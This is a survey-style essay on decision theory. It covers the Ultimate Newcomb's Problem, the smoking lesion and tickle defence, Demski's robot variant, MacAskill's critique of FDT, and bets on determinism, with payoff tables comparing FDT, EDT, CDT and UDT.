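An FDT agent takes one box. In *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb’s Problem* (2021), a reader argues for two-boxing much as an EDT agent would. Soares answers that the reader is assuming the numbers would still match if the agent chose differently. Omega's number depends on the agent's choice, but the lottery's number does not, so an agent that imagines choosing differently should imagine Omega's number changing and no longer matching the lottery's. The choice is then between $1,000,000 and $1,000, with the same chance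 of winning the lottery either way. As with Drescher's digit and the termites, the agent appears to control the lottery because it observes a common effect.

This advice is uncomfortable when the numbers match, because an agent that always one-boxes can then infer that the number is almost certainly prime and that it has lost the lottery. The agent gets $1,000,000, while a two-boxer who sees a match nearly always gets $2,001,000.

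### What each policy earns

To compare the theories, Soares assumes that Omega matches the lottery number whenever it can, and writes the payoffs in terms of the probability c that the lottery number is composite. If Omega is never wrong, it can match the lottery number only if the agent would respond to a match by one-boxing when the number is prime and two-boxing when it is composite.

Take the EDT agent. If the lottery number is prime, Omega cannot match it, because the agent would two-box on the match and Omega would have shown a prime to a two-boxer. It has to show a different prime. The agent then one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. If the lottery number is composite, Omega can match it, and the agent two-boxes and gets $2,001,000. The average is $1,000,000 × (1 − c) + $2,001,000 × c, which simplifies to $1M + $1.001M × c. The other policies work out in the same way:

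| Policy | Lottery number prime | Lottery number composite | Average | At c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box (FDT, UDT) | match, $1,000,000 | no match, $3,000,000 | $1M + $2M × c | $2,800,000 |
| Two-box only on a match (EDT) | no match, $1,000,000 | match, $2,001,000 | $1M + $1.001M × c | $1,900,900 |
| One-box only on a match | match, $1,000,000 | no match, $2,001,000 | $1M + $1.001M × c | $1,900,900 |
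| Always two-box (CDT) | no match, $1,000 | match, $2,001,000 | $1,000 + $2M × c | $1,801,000 |

UDT 1.1 compares these four policies using the prior and picks the best one. All four win the lottery equally often, so their payoffs differ only in the money from Omega and box A. The EDT agent gives up $999,000 whenever the lottery number is composite, and the CDT agent gives it up every time.

At c = 0.9, the EDT agent and the one-boxer both win the lottery on nine days out of ten. The EDT agent sees a match on each of its winning days, while the one-boxer wins on days without a match. As one of Yudkowsky's readers put it, two-boxing only moves the coincidences onto the winning days, at a cost of nearly a million dollars each.

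### The missing matching rule

Several readers objected that Soares had evaluated the theories under a condition absent from the problem. Yudkowsky does not specify how Omega chooses when both a matching number and a different one would make its forecast correct. For the EDT agent, this happens whenever the lottery number is composite. Omega can match it, and the agent will two-box, or show a prime, and the agent will one-box.

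Let m be the probability that Omega chooses to match in that situation. The EDT agent then averages:

$1M + $2M × c − $999,000 × m × c

Soares assumes m = 1, the worst case for EDT. One reader proposed the opposite rule, under which Omega shows a prime whenever the lottery number is composite. Then m = 0, so the EDT agent never sees a match, always one-boxes and earns the same as the FDT agent.

Soares agreed that the problem is not fully specified, and said that noticing which missing details matter is part of analysing such problems. In his view, these details do not change how the theories rank, except that some rules produce ties. The formula supports this view, and so does a more general argument. If Omega is always right, each day the agent gets either $1,000,000 from Omega or $1,000 from box A, and the lottery pays what it would have paid anyway. So whatever the matching rule, no policy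 can do better than getting the million every day.

Another reader complained that an EDT agent needs to know the rule before it can calculate anything. Soares replied that the agent would reach the same answer under every rule. For example, if Omega never matched composite numbers but sometimes made mistakes, a match would guarantee a prime, and the EDT agent would still take both boxes for the extra $1,000.

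One reader suggested a rule that fits the story better than Soares's does, and under it EDT loses little. Suppose the numbers come from a pool of 1,000 primes and 1,000 composites that are hard to factor. The lottery draws any of them at random, and Omega picks at random among those that would make its forecast correct. When the lottery number is composite, all 1,000 primes and the one matching number qualify for an EDT agent. So m is 1/1,001, and with c = 0.5 the agent loses about $499 per game out of an average of $2,000,000. Matches come about once in two thousand games, which fits the few thousand games the agent has played. Its policy is still worse, but the loss would be hard to detect from its record.

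Yudkowsky also says that Omega chooses its number independently of the lottery's, which cannot be true for an EDT agent. If Omega ignored the lottery, it would nearly always show primes to an agent that nearly always one-boxes. Almost every match would then be a prime on which the agent two-boxes, and Omega would be wrong in exactly the cases where it is supposed to be 99.9% accurate. To stay that accurate, Omega has to look at the lottery number before choosing its own. The case for one-boxing requires only that the lottery draws its number without regard to Omega or the agent.

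### Luck, opportunity and averages

A defender of EDT can object to averaging over days on which the numbers differ, since the agent knows that they match today. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, similarly object that the averages in Arntzenius's baseball bet cover the wrong population of acts. One of Yudkowsky's readers answered this kind of objection by saying that an agent misses the lottery's $2,000,000 through bad luck, but misses Omega's $1,000,000 because of how it chooses.

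A CDT agent will reject half of that answer, saying, as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, that Omega offered the million only to one-boxers. The lottery therefore adds little to the original argument against CDT, but it adds more to the argument against EDT, because EDT's reason for two-boxing concerns the lottery, where everyone has the same chance of winning.

Ian Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, builds a decision problem on this point alone. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has forecast the agent's choice and set a light. The light is on if the box holds the check and the predictor forecast that the agent would take it for free. It is off if the box holds the bill and the predictor forecast that the agent would pay. In the other two cases, the predictor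 tossed another coin to set the light.

With a perfect predictor, an EDT agent that sees the light before choosing has these expected payoffs:

| | Pay $3,000 | Take the box for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

The EDT agent pays in both cases, although paying has no effect on what the box holds. It loses $2,000 on average, while an agent that never pays gains $1,000. Wells also lets the agent spend $2,000 to avoid seeing the light. An EDT agent that foresees its own reaction accepts this offer and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. CDT does as well here as any updateless theory. The coin gives every agent the same odds, so EDT's defenders cannot blame its losses on unequal opportunities.

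Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells's example could represent any of four decision problems, and that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, gives another sequence of choices in which EDT foreseeably does worse. But he warns against drawing strong conclusions from such results, because for almost any two theories there are cases where one earns more on average than the other. The same caution applies to Soares's comparison. The better reason to distrust EDT's answer is that it relies on a link between the choice and the lottery that would disappear if the agent chose differently.

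### When the lottery does depend on the choice

One-boxers can ignore the lottery only because their policy doesn't affect what it pays. *Newcomb's Lottery Problem* (Heighn, 2022) makes the payout depend on the agent's policy. The numbers now run from 1 to 1,000. Omega shows one-boxers a non-prime number and gives them the million, and it shows two-boxers a prime. The lottery pays $4,000,000 if its own number and Omega's are both prime. Since 168 of the thousand numbers are prime, always two-boxing is worth $1,000 + 0.168 × $4,000,000 = $673,000, while always one-boxing is worth $1,000,000. If the lottery prize is $8,000,000, always two-boxing is better, at $1,345,000. If Omega knows the lottery number in advance and the agent can tell whether it is prime, the agent does better still by two-boxing only when the lottery number is prime.

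The choice can also affect the lottery winnings by affecting who gets to play. *The Interrupted Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2013) describes a game that takes place only when the numbers match. Omega assures the agent that it will not use this decision when simulating the agent for other problems. This assurance alone is no reason to two-box, because Omega still has to predict the choice in this game. But since the numbers must match, Omega invites only one-boxers when the lottery number is prime and only two-boxers when it is composite. One-boxers therefore earn $1,000,000 per game played, and two-boxers earn $2,001,000.

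The payoff per game is not enough to settle the choice, because one-boxers and two-boxers may not play equally often. It also matters what happens to people whom Omega does not invite:

| How Omega selects players | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Two-boxing is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| It waits for a suitable day, so everyone plays once | $1M | $2.001M | always |
| There is one draw, and anyone who does not play gets nothing | $1M × (1 − c) | $2.001M × c | c is above about 0.333 |
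| There is one draw, and the lottery also pays people who do not play | $1M × (1 − c) + $2M × c | $2.001M × c | c is above about 0.999 |

The post's author considers the middle row with c = 0.5. Each type of agent gets into half the games, and two-boxers make about twice as much per game played, so they average $1,000,500 against $500,000 for one-boxers. With c = 0.2, two-boxers would still earn more per game played, but they would play so rarely that they would average only $400,200, against $800,000 for one-boxers.

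CDT and EDT agents in the game two-box in every row, since they consider only what happens once they are playing. A UDT agent also counts the draws in which it doesn't play, so it follows the last column. As one reader of the post explained, two-boxing raises the prior probability of playing on a day when the lottery number is composite, rather than making the number composite. In the last row this gains almost nothing, because the agent would have collected the lottery prize without playing.

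Because the agent has played thousands of earlier games, we can infer that it plays whether or not the numbers match, and that it reached today's match by chance. This counts against an argument for two-boxing made by some readers of the original problem, who said that the story guarantees a match, as if its author had picked out that day.

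## The smoking lesion: a shared cause and no predictor

In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer, and nobody predicts the agent's choice. Smoking is harmless. Smokers and non-smokers with the lesion get cancer equally often, as do smokers and non-smokers without it. Susan, the agent, would enjoy smoking whether or not she is going to get cancer, but would gladly give it up to avoid cancer. Neal knows of nobody who thinks she should refrain.

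### What the correlation recommends

Suppose Susan assigns a utility of 10 to smoking and −100 to cancer. One person in five has the lesion, everyone with it gets cancer, and nobody else does. Of people with the lesion, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. In a population of a thousand, 160 smokers have the lesion and 160 do not, so half of all smokers will get cancer. Among the 680 non-smokers, 40 will get cancer, or about 6%.

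| | Smoke | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| CDT: the chance of a lesion is 20% either way | 10 − 20 = −10 | −20 |
| Naive EDT: the chance is 50% for smokers, 6% for others | 10 − 50 = −40 | −6 |

CDT recommends smoking, and FDT agrees because the lesion does not depend on the output of Susan's decision procedure. If EDT simply applies the population's statistics to Susan, it recommends refraining, and would do so whenever smoking raised the probability of the lesion by more than 0.1. If a healthy non-smoker cites a dying smoker's cancer as evidence that she chose badly, the smoker can answer that she would have had the lesion whether or not she smoked.

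### The tickle defence

Naive EDT treats Susan as a random member of the population, but she knows more about herself than that. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, she can notice the craving before she decides. Philosophers call such a sign a tickle, and the argument that it rescues EDT is called the tickle defence.

Suppose that seven eighths of people with the lesion have the craving, along with one eighth of everyone else. With or without the lesion, 90% of people who have the craving smoke and 10% of people who lack it do. These figures give the same smoking rates as before. In the population of a thousand, 175 people with the lesion and 100 without it have the craving, so someone who notices the craving has the lesion with probability 0.64. Smoking does not raise this probability further, because the lesion affects smoking only through the craving. Under EDT,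 the expected utility is now 10 − 64 = −54 for smoking and −64 for refraining, so Susan smokes.

The philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey extended the defence to cases without a literal craving. Eells argued that a shared cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. If the agent already knows those beliefs and desires, its act therefore gives it no further evidence about the cause.

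David Lewis accepted this for fully rational agents, if rationality includes self-knowledge, but replied that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Such a person may be influenced by something besides her beliefs and desires, or may not know how strong her beliefs and desires are until she acts. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) answers that CDT is also demanding, since it requires an agent to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis. He argues that we should therefore compare the best versions of both theories. That is a reasonable way to compare the theories as ideals, but in the smoking lesion case EDT still gives worse advice than CDT to a person with poor self-knowledge.

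Huttegger is more concerned with a problem that Brian Skyrms found in the defence. Both model deliberation as a gradual process and apply the model to Newcomb's problem, but the reasoning also applies to the lesion. Let p be the agent's current probability that it will smoke, and let the gap be how much more likely cancer is if it smokes than if it refrains. With Susan's payoffs, smoking looks better when the gap is below 0.1. In Skyrms's model, p rises while smoking looks better and falls while refraining looks better. The gap closes as the agent becomes sure of either choice.

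An undecided agent starts with a wide gap, so p falls. As p approaches zero, the gap narrows to 0.1, the two acts look equally good, and deliberation stops. The agent is then almost sure it will refrain, and still sees smoking as bad news. An agent ends up smoking only if it was nearly sure from the start that it would.

In Huttegger's model, the gap closes instead because the agent keeps learning about its own attitudes, which it can do even when the two acts are tied. At first p may fall, but once the gap drops below 0.1, p rises again and goes to 1, so deliberation leads to smoking from any starting point. This assumes that introspection eventually reveals nearly everything the act would reveal. Huttegger admits that it may not, for instance if the agent thinks a predictor understands the agent's decision-making better than the agent does.

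The model also creates a problem for those who defend EDT because it takes one box. In its original setting, the model leads EDT to take both boxes, so these defenders must explain why introspection works on lesions but not on predictors. One possible explanation is that people can notice a craving before they decide, but cannot know the conclusion of their reasoning before they reach it, even though a predictor that simulates them has already computed it.

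### Robots that do not know what they like

Abram Demski thinks that the original story is inconsistent if everyone follows EDT, because everyone would then refrain from smoking and the lesion could not make people more likely to smoke. His *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) fixes this by using robots that lack self-knowledge. One part of each robot holds its beliefs about the world but has no information about what the robot wants. Another part combines those beliefs with the robot's utility function and picks an act. The robot cannot observe its own calculations, so it never feels a tickle and can learn what it likes only from what it does.

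Half of the robots love smoking and half do not. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys all of them, whether they smoke or not. The robots know all this, but they have not seen the list. Their payoffs are:

| | Smokes, destroyed | Smokes, survives | Refrains, destroyed | Refrains, survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | −90 | 10 | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot | −101 | −1 | −100 | 0 |

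Let s be the probability that a robot is a smoke-lover given that it smokes, and r the probability given that it refrains. For a smoke-lover following EDT, smoking is worth 10 − 100 × s and refraining is worth −100 × r. It therefore smokes only if s − r is less than 0.1, the same threshold as Susan's.

Demski also assumes that every robot smokes at random with a tiny probability ε. The other robots smoke only at random. If smoke-lovers did the same, smoking would not be evidence of a robot's type, s and r would both be 0.5, and smoke-lovers would choose to smoke. But if all smoke-lovers smoked, s would be close to 1 and r close to 0, and they would choose to refrain. The population settles where the two acts are equally good for a smoke-lover. Since nearly every robot refrains, r is about 0.5, so s must be about 0.6. This happens when smoke-lovers smoke with probability 1.5 × ε.

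So nearly all smoke-lovers give up smoking, and the hunter destroys them anyway, which leaves them with −100. A smoke-lover following CDT puts its chance of being destroyed at 0.5 whatever it does, so it expects −40 from smoking and −50 from refraining. It smokes and ends up with −90.

Choosing from the prior does not help the EDT robots. An updateless agent sets aside what it has observed, but these robots have observed nothing about their type, and their prior already gives each type a probability of 0.5. Updateless EDT evaluates a policy of smoking by conditioning on the robot having that policy. A robot's utility function helps determine which policy it picks, so having the policy is evidence of being a smoke-lover, just as smoking was. The probabilities s and r are unchanged, and the robot still refrains. Updateless CDT intervenes on the policy, which cuts its link to the utility function,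 so the chance of being destroyed stays at 0.5 and a smoke-lover smokes.

The robots' correlation comes from how they are built, so it is already in their prior, unlike the correlation in the termite letter. Choosing from the prior removes only the correlations that later observations create.

One reader suggested that the robots could escape by adopting a program that consults their true utility function and then follows CDT. Demski answered that robots that dislike smoking would not want this. They don't know that they dislike it, so they think such a program might smoke, which would be a loss by their own utility function. They would rather write the dislike directly into the program, but that would reveal their type.

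### Does the example favour CDT?

Another reader of *Smoking Lesion Steelman* changed the payoffs so that CDT seems to go wrong. The robots no longer mind being destroyed. Smoke-lovers who smoke get 10 if the hunter then destroys them and −90 if they survive, because survivors fall ill. They get 0 if they don't smoke. The other robots have no reason to smoke.

A smoke-lover following EDT reasons that if it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover, so the hunter will destroy it and it will gain 10 from smoking. This reasoning is correct, and it smokes. A smoke-lover following CDT puts its chance of being destroyed at 0.5, so it values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and refrains. Smoking would have gained it 10, because the hunter is certain to destroy it.

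The reader traced both failures to an inconsistency in the robots. A smoke-lover considers that it may not love smoking, but still values the outcome in that case as a smoke-lover would. It could instead evaluate each possibility using the utility function it would have if that possibility were true. With Demski's original payoffs, smoking would then be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 to every robot, and refraining would be worth −50. Robots of both types would smoke, so smoking would no longer be evidence of a robot's type.

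A third reader defended CDT with a story about a magic sword that leads good people to heroic deeds and makes evil people itch for the rest of their lives. In a society where half the people are evil and nobody can tell which type they themselves are, leaving the sword alone seems sensible, even for someone who is good. A person who feels a warm glow at the thought of wielding it has extra evidence about their type, but the robots have no such feelings.

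Demski wanted a rule that lets an agent learn from its act without treating the act as a way to control its own utility function. He tried comparing each act with its alternative, using the beliefs the agent would have after choosing that act. With the changed payoffs, a smoke-lover who uses the beliefs it would have after smoking finds smoking 10 better than refraining. But if it would consider both types equally likely after refraining, those beliefs make refraining 40 better than smoking, so an agent following this rule refrains as well. Demski agreed that the rule achieved less than he had hoped.

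The robots are therefore weak evidence for CDT. Demski himself calls them a bad design, though he thinks they are a fair model of how little people know about some of their own values. What the example shows about updatelessness does not depend on whether CDT is right.

### Calibrated decision problems

In 2026, Demski proposed a test of whether a problem can fairly be used to judge a given decision procedure. As in his argument about acts and policies, he treats a problem as a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a world. To apply the test, we run the problem with the procedure in it and compare the results with the beliefs the problem assigns to the agent. The problem is calibrated for that procedure if, at each point where the procedure has to choose, the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities given what the agent has observed.

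Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes passes the test. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and fills the large box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing that box full. A CDT agent would take both boxes, so it finds the large box empty 99% of the time. A UDT agent would leave the $1,000, so it finds the large box full 99% of the time. Both agents have true beliefs about the predictor's accuracy and about the box in front of them. If the predictor is perfect, the CDT agent never sees a full box, and the test doesn't cover observations that have no chance of occurring. The predictor may still check what the agent's decision procedure would do if the box were full.

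The smoking lesion fails because its statistics depend on which decision rule people follow. In the story, 80% of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. If everyone follows CDT and enjoys smoking, both figures become 100%. If everyone follows a rule that refrains, both become 0%. A single CDT agent living among ordinary people can believe the statistics, but not that they apply to it, since it knows that it would smoke with or without the lesion.

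EDT cannot evaluate an act that has probability zero, so it needs an extra assumption. Demski prefers to assume that agents occasionally take every act by accident. If EDT agents like Susan otherwise refrained from smoking, they would smoke equally rarely with and without the lesion, so smoking would not be evidence of the lesion. Once their beliefs reflected this, EDT would recommend smoking. This supports the tickle defence without requiring introspection, since the agents need only learn how agents like themselves behave.

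When a test fails because its situation could never arise for a rule, Demski usually counts this in the rule's favour, since the rule can't make a mistake there. Lewis's reply challenges this view, because an agent with mistaken beliefs about itself still has to choose. Demski answers that designers don't build in flaws on purpose and that agents should learn about their own behaviour over time. But he concedes that agents can be deeply mistaken and that Bayesian learning doesn't always correct them.

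The robots' beliefs about how often each type smokes are true once the population settles, so the smoking robots avoid the fault in the original smoking lesion problem. It is less clear whether they pass the whole test, because the procedure receives a smoke-lover's utility function along with beliefs that give a one-half chance of being a smoke-lover. Those beliefs are false if we count the utility function as something the procedure observes.

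Demski also describes a stricter test, in which the agent's beliefs must be accurate even when a predictor is only imagining the agent. An agent that sees a full box would then have to allow that it might itself be imaginary, which can give even an updateful agent a reason to leave the $1,000. The choice of test therefore favours one side of the dispute about updating. Demski leans towards the looser test because it allows more problems, but he is not sure that it is more general.

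### Where a lesion ends and a predictor begins

FDT ignores a lesion but responds to a predictor, so it needs a way to tell them apart. MacAskill (2019) argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that no sharp line separates them. Suppose a physical condition S makes people more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. S works like a lesion, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose S affects the box through another agent, who examines S, sees that it will make someone take one box, and puts the money in. FDT's supporters would presumably now recommend taking one box.

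MacAskill asks why it should matter so much that another agent is involved. That agent might understand little or only part of what it is doing. We could also make S itself more complicated and agent-like in small steps until it becomes a predictor. At some step, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one.

Demski replies that every theory of expected utility has switches like this. If one act is worth 1 and another 0.999, a small change can reverse the recommendation. CDT's advice can also switch when the agent becomes slightly more confident in one causal story than in another.

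This answers only part of the objection. In Demski's examples the two acts are almost equally good when the advice switches, so little is at stake. If logical dependence were all or nothing, a tiny change in S could alter the value of taking one box by nearly a million dollars. FDT can avoid such a jump if dependence comes in degrees or the agent is uncertain about it. Let d be the probability that the forecast follows the output of the agent's procedure, and suppose that the forecast is otherwise fixed. Then:

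Value of one box − value of both boxes = 1,000,000 × d − 1,000

The difference changes smoothly with d, and the advice switches at d = 0.001, where the two choices are equally good. Sjölander found the same threshold for the effect of a population's decision theory on its forecasts.

FDT's supporters can also deny that an agent's involvement makes the difference. They can say that FDT's recommendation depends on whether the forecast would have changed if the agent had reasoned to a different conclusion while S stayed the same. If a person making the forecast treats S only as a sign, like a bowling score, the forecast would have been the same, so FDT still recommends taking both boxes. But the forecast might have been different if that person uses S to work out how the agent will reason. MacAskill describes a similar case in which the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and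 the English two. Demski suggested that FDT could accept taking both boxes there. MacAskill objects that the original argument for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

The smooth formula also assumes that there is a fact for d to be about. MacAskill doubts this, and imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute different things if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same thing if its absence marks a negative number abroad. He thinks nothing in the machines themselves settles which interpretation is right. Demski replies that we need an account of what a physical system computes for other purposes too, such as saying which systems can suffer. That is a good reason to look for such an account, but FDT depends on one that nobody has found yet.

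### From a lesion to a forecast in small steps

Neal also moves gradually from the lesion to Newcomb's problem, but he argues that the right advice stays the same for most of the way. He begins with the ordinary lesion, where Susan should smoke. He then changes how the lesion works so that there is no tickle. Everyone wants to smoke and knows the same facts about cancer, but the lesion makes people more likely to follow a decision rule that recommends smoking, such as CDT. Deciding to smoke then gives Susan new evidence that she has the lesion, because no craving has already revealed it.

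Ahmed considers such a lesion absurd because it would also have to make people smoke who don't know about the correlation, and in that case CDT and EDT give the same advice. Neal answers that everyone in his story knows about it. Eells argued that a shared cause can't affect which rule a rational person follows. Neal replies that decades of argument over Newcomb's problem show that careful people can follow the wrong rule and still think themselves rational. He adds that if we noticed that people who make good decisions get cancer more often than people who make bad ones, few of us would start making bad decisions to protect our health.

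Neal also asks whether someone in this situation should pay a small sum to learn whether they have the lesion, assuming the knowledge has no other use. EDT seems to recommend paying, even though the person would then smoke whatever the result, and Neal finds this irrational. The philosopher John Pollock made a similar argument about a $500 test for a gene that reveals the forecast in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed gives his usual answer that the test changes the problem.

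Neal leaves open another reply for a defender of EDT. A person who already knows which rule they follow has learned whatever can be inferred from it about the lesion. Their act then gives them no further evidence, just as it gives none to someone who already knows about their craving. Neal's example therefore works only if people discover their rule by deciding, which is plausible for many people but less so for an agent that can read its own code.

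The next step is the impersonal Newcomb problem, where one forecast covers everyone. The shared causes are obscure. If most people in Toronto choose as you do, the reason could be the climate, shared genes or a book from a local shop. Neal argues that, as in the town of Norwegians and Italians, you don't need to know which cause is responsible.

A predictor can forecast a person's choice from the group they belong to. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. A predictor that always guesses each group's majority choice correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it also forecasts one box for a random 14% of the larger group, it correctly predicts 77% of each. This is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, provided the agent doesn't know its own group or learn anything else that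 undermines the figure. Neal sees the groups as lesions with more complicated histories, and recommends taking both boxes.

Neal's advice changes only when the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts in enough detail to create a conscious being. This looks open to MacAskill's objection too, since we could improve a crude model of a person bit by bit until it became conscious. But Neal's reasoning also allows a gradual answer, based on the agent's probability w of being the simulation. If the agent cares about the real person's money either way, taking one box is better under CDT when 1,000,000 × w exceeds 1,000 × (1 − w), which means w is above about 0.001. Neal's CDT agent must therefore judge whether a model of it is conscious, while an FDT agent must judge whether the model runs the same computation.

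## Bets on the distant past and the laws of nature

In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion makes smoking more likely but does not determine who smokes. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the state of the world at any earlier time determines everything an agent will do. The agent's choice then correlates perfectly with facts from before the agent existed, even if nobody has predicted the choice.

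### A bet that is sure to lose

Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, turns this correlation into a bet. Bob has written a proposition P on a slip of paper, and Alice must choose between two bets on it. P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause Alice to take Bet 2. The payoffs are:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

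Alice is certain that determinism is true and that she cannot affect the past. Let p be her probability for P. Under CDT, p is the same for both bets, so Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 dollars and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10 dollars. Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is.

But if Alice takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*, Ahmed concludes that this refutes CDT, because it recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win.

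EDT recommends Bet 2 only if Alice's probability for determinism is above 9/11, or about 82%, since only then does Bet 2 have the higher expected payoff. If the world is indeterministic, P is false whichever bet she takes.

A causal theorist can answer that Bet 1 dominates Bet 2, just as two-boxing dominates one-boxing. This answer is weaker for Alice than for a two-boxer. A two-boxer who finds an empty box can say that one-boxing would have left her with nothing. Alice can likewise say that Bet 2 would have cost her $10, but she is certain that this loss occurs in no world with the same past and laws of nature as hers.

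Schwarz argues in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that much depends on how Bob words P. If P says only that the past causes Alice to take Bet 2, she can make it false by taking Bet 1, so CDT also recommends Bet 2. Mentioning the laws of "the actual world" creates a different confusion. A bet that everything is as it actually is cannot lose, but if Alice imagines having bet against it, something would have been different from how it actually is, so she seems to conclude that she would have won.

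Bob also needs a way to settle the bet. If he settles it by watching what Alice does, the payoff depends on her act and not on the past, and CDT again recommends Bet 2. For the case to challenge CDT, P should be something like a long list of possible states of the world ten thousand years ago, which Bob checks against a record of the actual state. Schwarz thinks this version is Newcomb's problem, with P in the role of the prediction, and that Bet 1 looks like the better choice.

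### Two problems with one theory of physics

Schwarz finds a bet on the laws themselves more troubling. Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021) combines such a bet with a Newcomb problem. Both concern a deterministic theory D, which Alice thinks is more likely true than false.

In the first problem, Alice raises her hand to endorse D or keeps it down to deny D. She wants only to endorse a truth or deny a falsehood. She is sure that her hand has no effect on the laws of nature, so it seems obvious that she should raise it.

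In the second problem, let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that she raises her hand. She gets a large amount M if H is true, and a small amount T if she keeps her hand down. She can't affect what happened in 1900, so a causal theorist who takes two boxes should also tell her to keep her hand down.

Each answer is easy to defend alone, but they are in tension. According to Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism*, a causal theorist wants to hold fixed everything outside the agent's control. That includes the past and the laws of nature, which together entail the act. So when Alice supposes that she acts differently, she also has to suppose that the past or the laws are different.

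David Lewis kept the past and let the laws give way. On his account, Alice should imagine the same history up to about the time of her choice, then a small violation of the laws. Suppose she is 90% sure of D and thinks that she is equally likely to raise her hand or not, whether or not D is true. There are three possibilities:

| | Probability | Would endorsing D be correct? | Would denying D be correct? |
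|---|---|---|---|
| D is true and leads her to raise her hand | 45% | yes | yes, because keeping it down would have broken D |
| D is true and leads her to keep it down | 45% | no, because raising it would have broken D | no |
| D is false | 10% | no | yes |

Denying D would be correct with probability 55% and endorsing it with probability 45%. The difference between these two figures is the probability that D is false, so Alice should deny D even if she is 99% confident in it.

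The philosopher Cian Dorr instead holds the laws fixed and lets the past differ, usually in tiny ways. On this view, endorsing D has a 90% probability of being correct. But in the second problem, supposing that she raises her hand makes H much more likely, so she should raise it to get M. Schwarz objects that nothing good would happen *because* she raised it.

Elga proves that no cleverer way of supposing will help. The proof covers every theory that rates an act by its expected value under some probability function that gives the act probability 1. EDT and the main versions of CDT all have this form. Give the possibilities these probabilities:

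| | D and H | H but not D | D but not H | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros appear because D and H together entail that she raises her hand, while D without H entails that she does not. Endorsing D is better in the first problem only if a > d + f. Keeping her hand down is better in the second only if M(a + b) < Md + T. This holds however small T is compared with M only if a + b ≤ d. So a must exceed d in the first problem but not in the second.

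Elga does not choose which assumption to drop. One option is to let the way of supposing vary with the decision, as in McNamara's contextualist approach in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*. Elga warns that such theories need a rule for problems that mix the two bets.

James Joyce suggests that an agent whose act is already determined faces no real choice, so it should evaluate its options as if determinism were false. Following this advice can be expensive. Suppose a bet on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise, while a bet on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 otherwise. By Joyce's reasoning, someone almost certain of determinism should bet against it.

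### Laws as predictors

*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) treats the laws as a very accurate predictor. Given the initial conditions, D predicts what Alice will do. She may be confident that D is true but have no idea what it predicts, because she does not know the initial conditions in enough detail. As she leans towards an act, she becomes more confident that D predicts it.

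Elga uses one set of beliefs for both problems, but Fusco argues that the prizes can change Alice's beliefs before she acts. In the first problem she can become confident that she will raise her hand, and in the second that she will keep it down. If Fusco is right, Elga's proof shows only that no single set of final beliefs supports both choices. Someone who starts both problems with the same beliefs might still be able to make both.

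Fusco illustrates this with an agent in Hoboken that can stay or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it forecast that the agent would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it forecast that the agent would go. If the agent is 75% sure it will stay, it values staying at $7.50 and going at $3.75. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, the agent therefore becomes surer of staying, and stays. Fusco would also permit going, because once the agent is sure it will go, going looks better.

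In a separate problem, a different predictor has paid the agent $20 if it forecast that the agent would stay, and another $5 is waiting in Secaucus. This is a Newcomb problem, so a CDT agent goes. The same starting beliefs lead the agent to stay in one problem and go in the other. If the agent faces both problems at once, it should add the prizes. Going then no longer dominates staying, so CDT has no fixed commitment to either.

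The reply works for Hoboken, but it does not seem to be enough for the laws. Assume that Alice's supposition always leaves the probability of H unchanged, as Fusco's own constraint on causally independent facts seems to require. In Elga's table, H has probability a + b if she raises her hand and d if she keeps it down, so a + b = d. Then a can never be greater than d, whatever her beliefs are, and endorsing D is never strictly better than denying it. Alice still needs to suppose differently in the two problems, as well as have different beliefs.

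### Knowing what the choice will reveal

*Decision and Foreknowledge* (Gallow 2021) defends CDT in related cases, where an oracle has revealed something about the consequences of your choice. Gallow argues that these cases raise no new problem for CDT, because the intuitions against it come from confusing control over the world with control over one's own beliefs.

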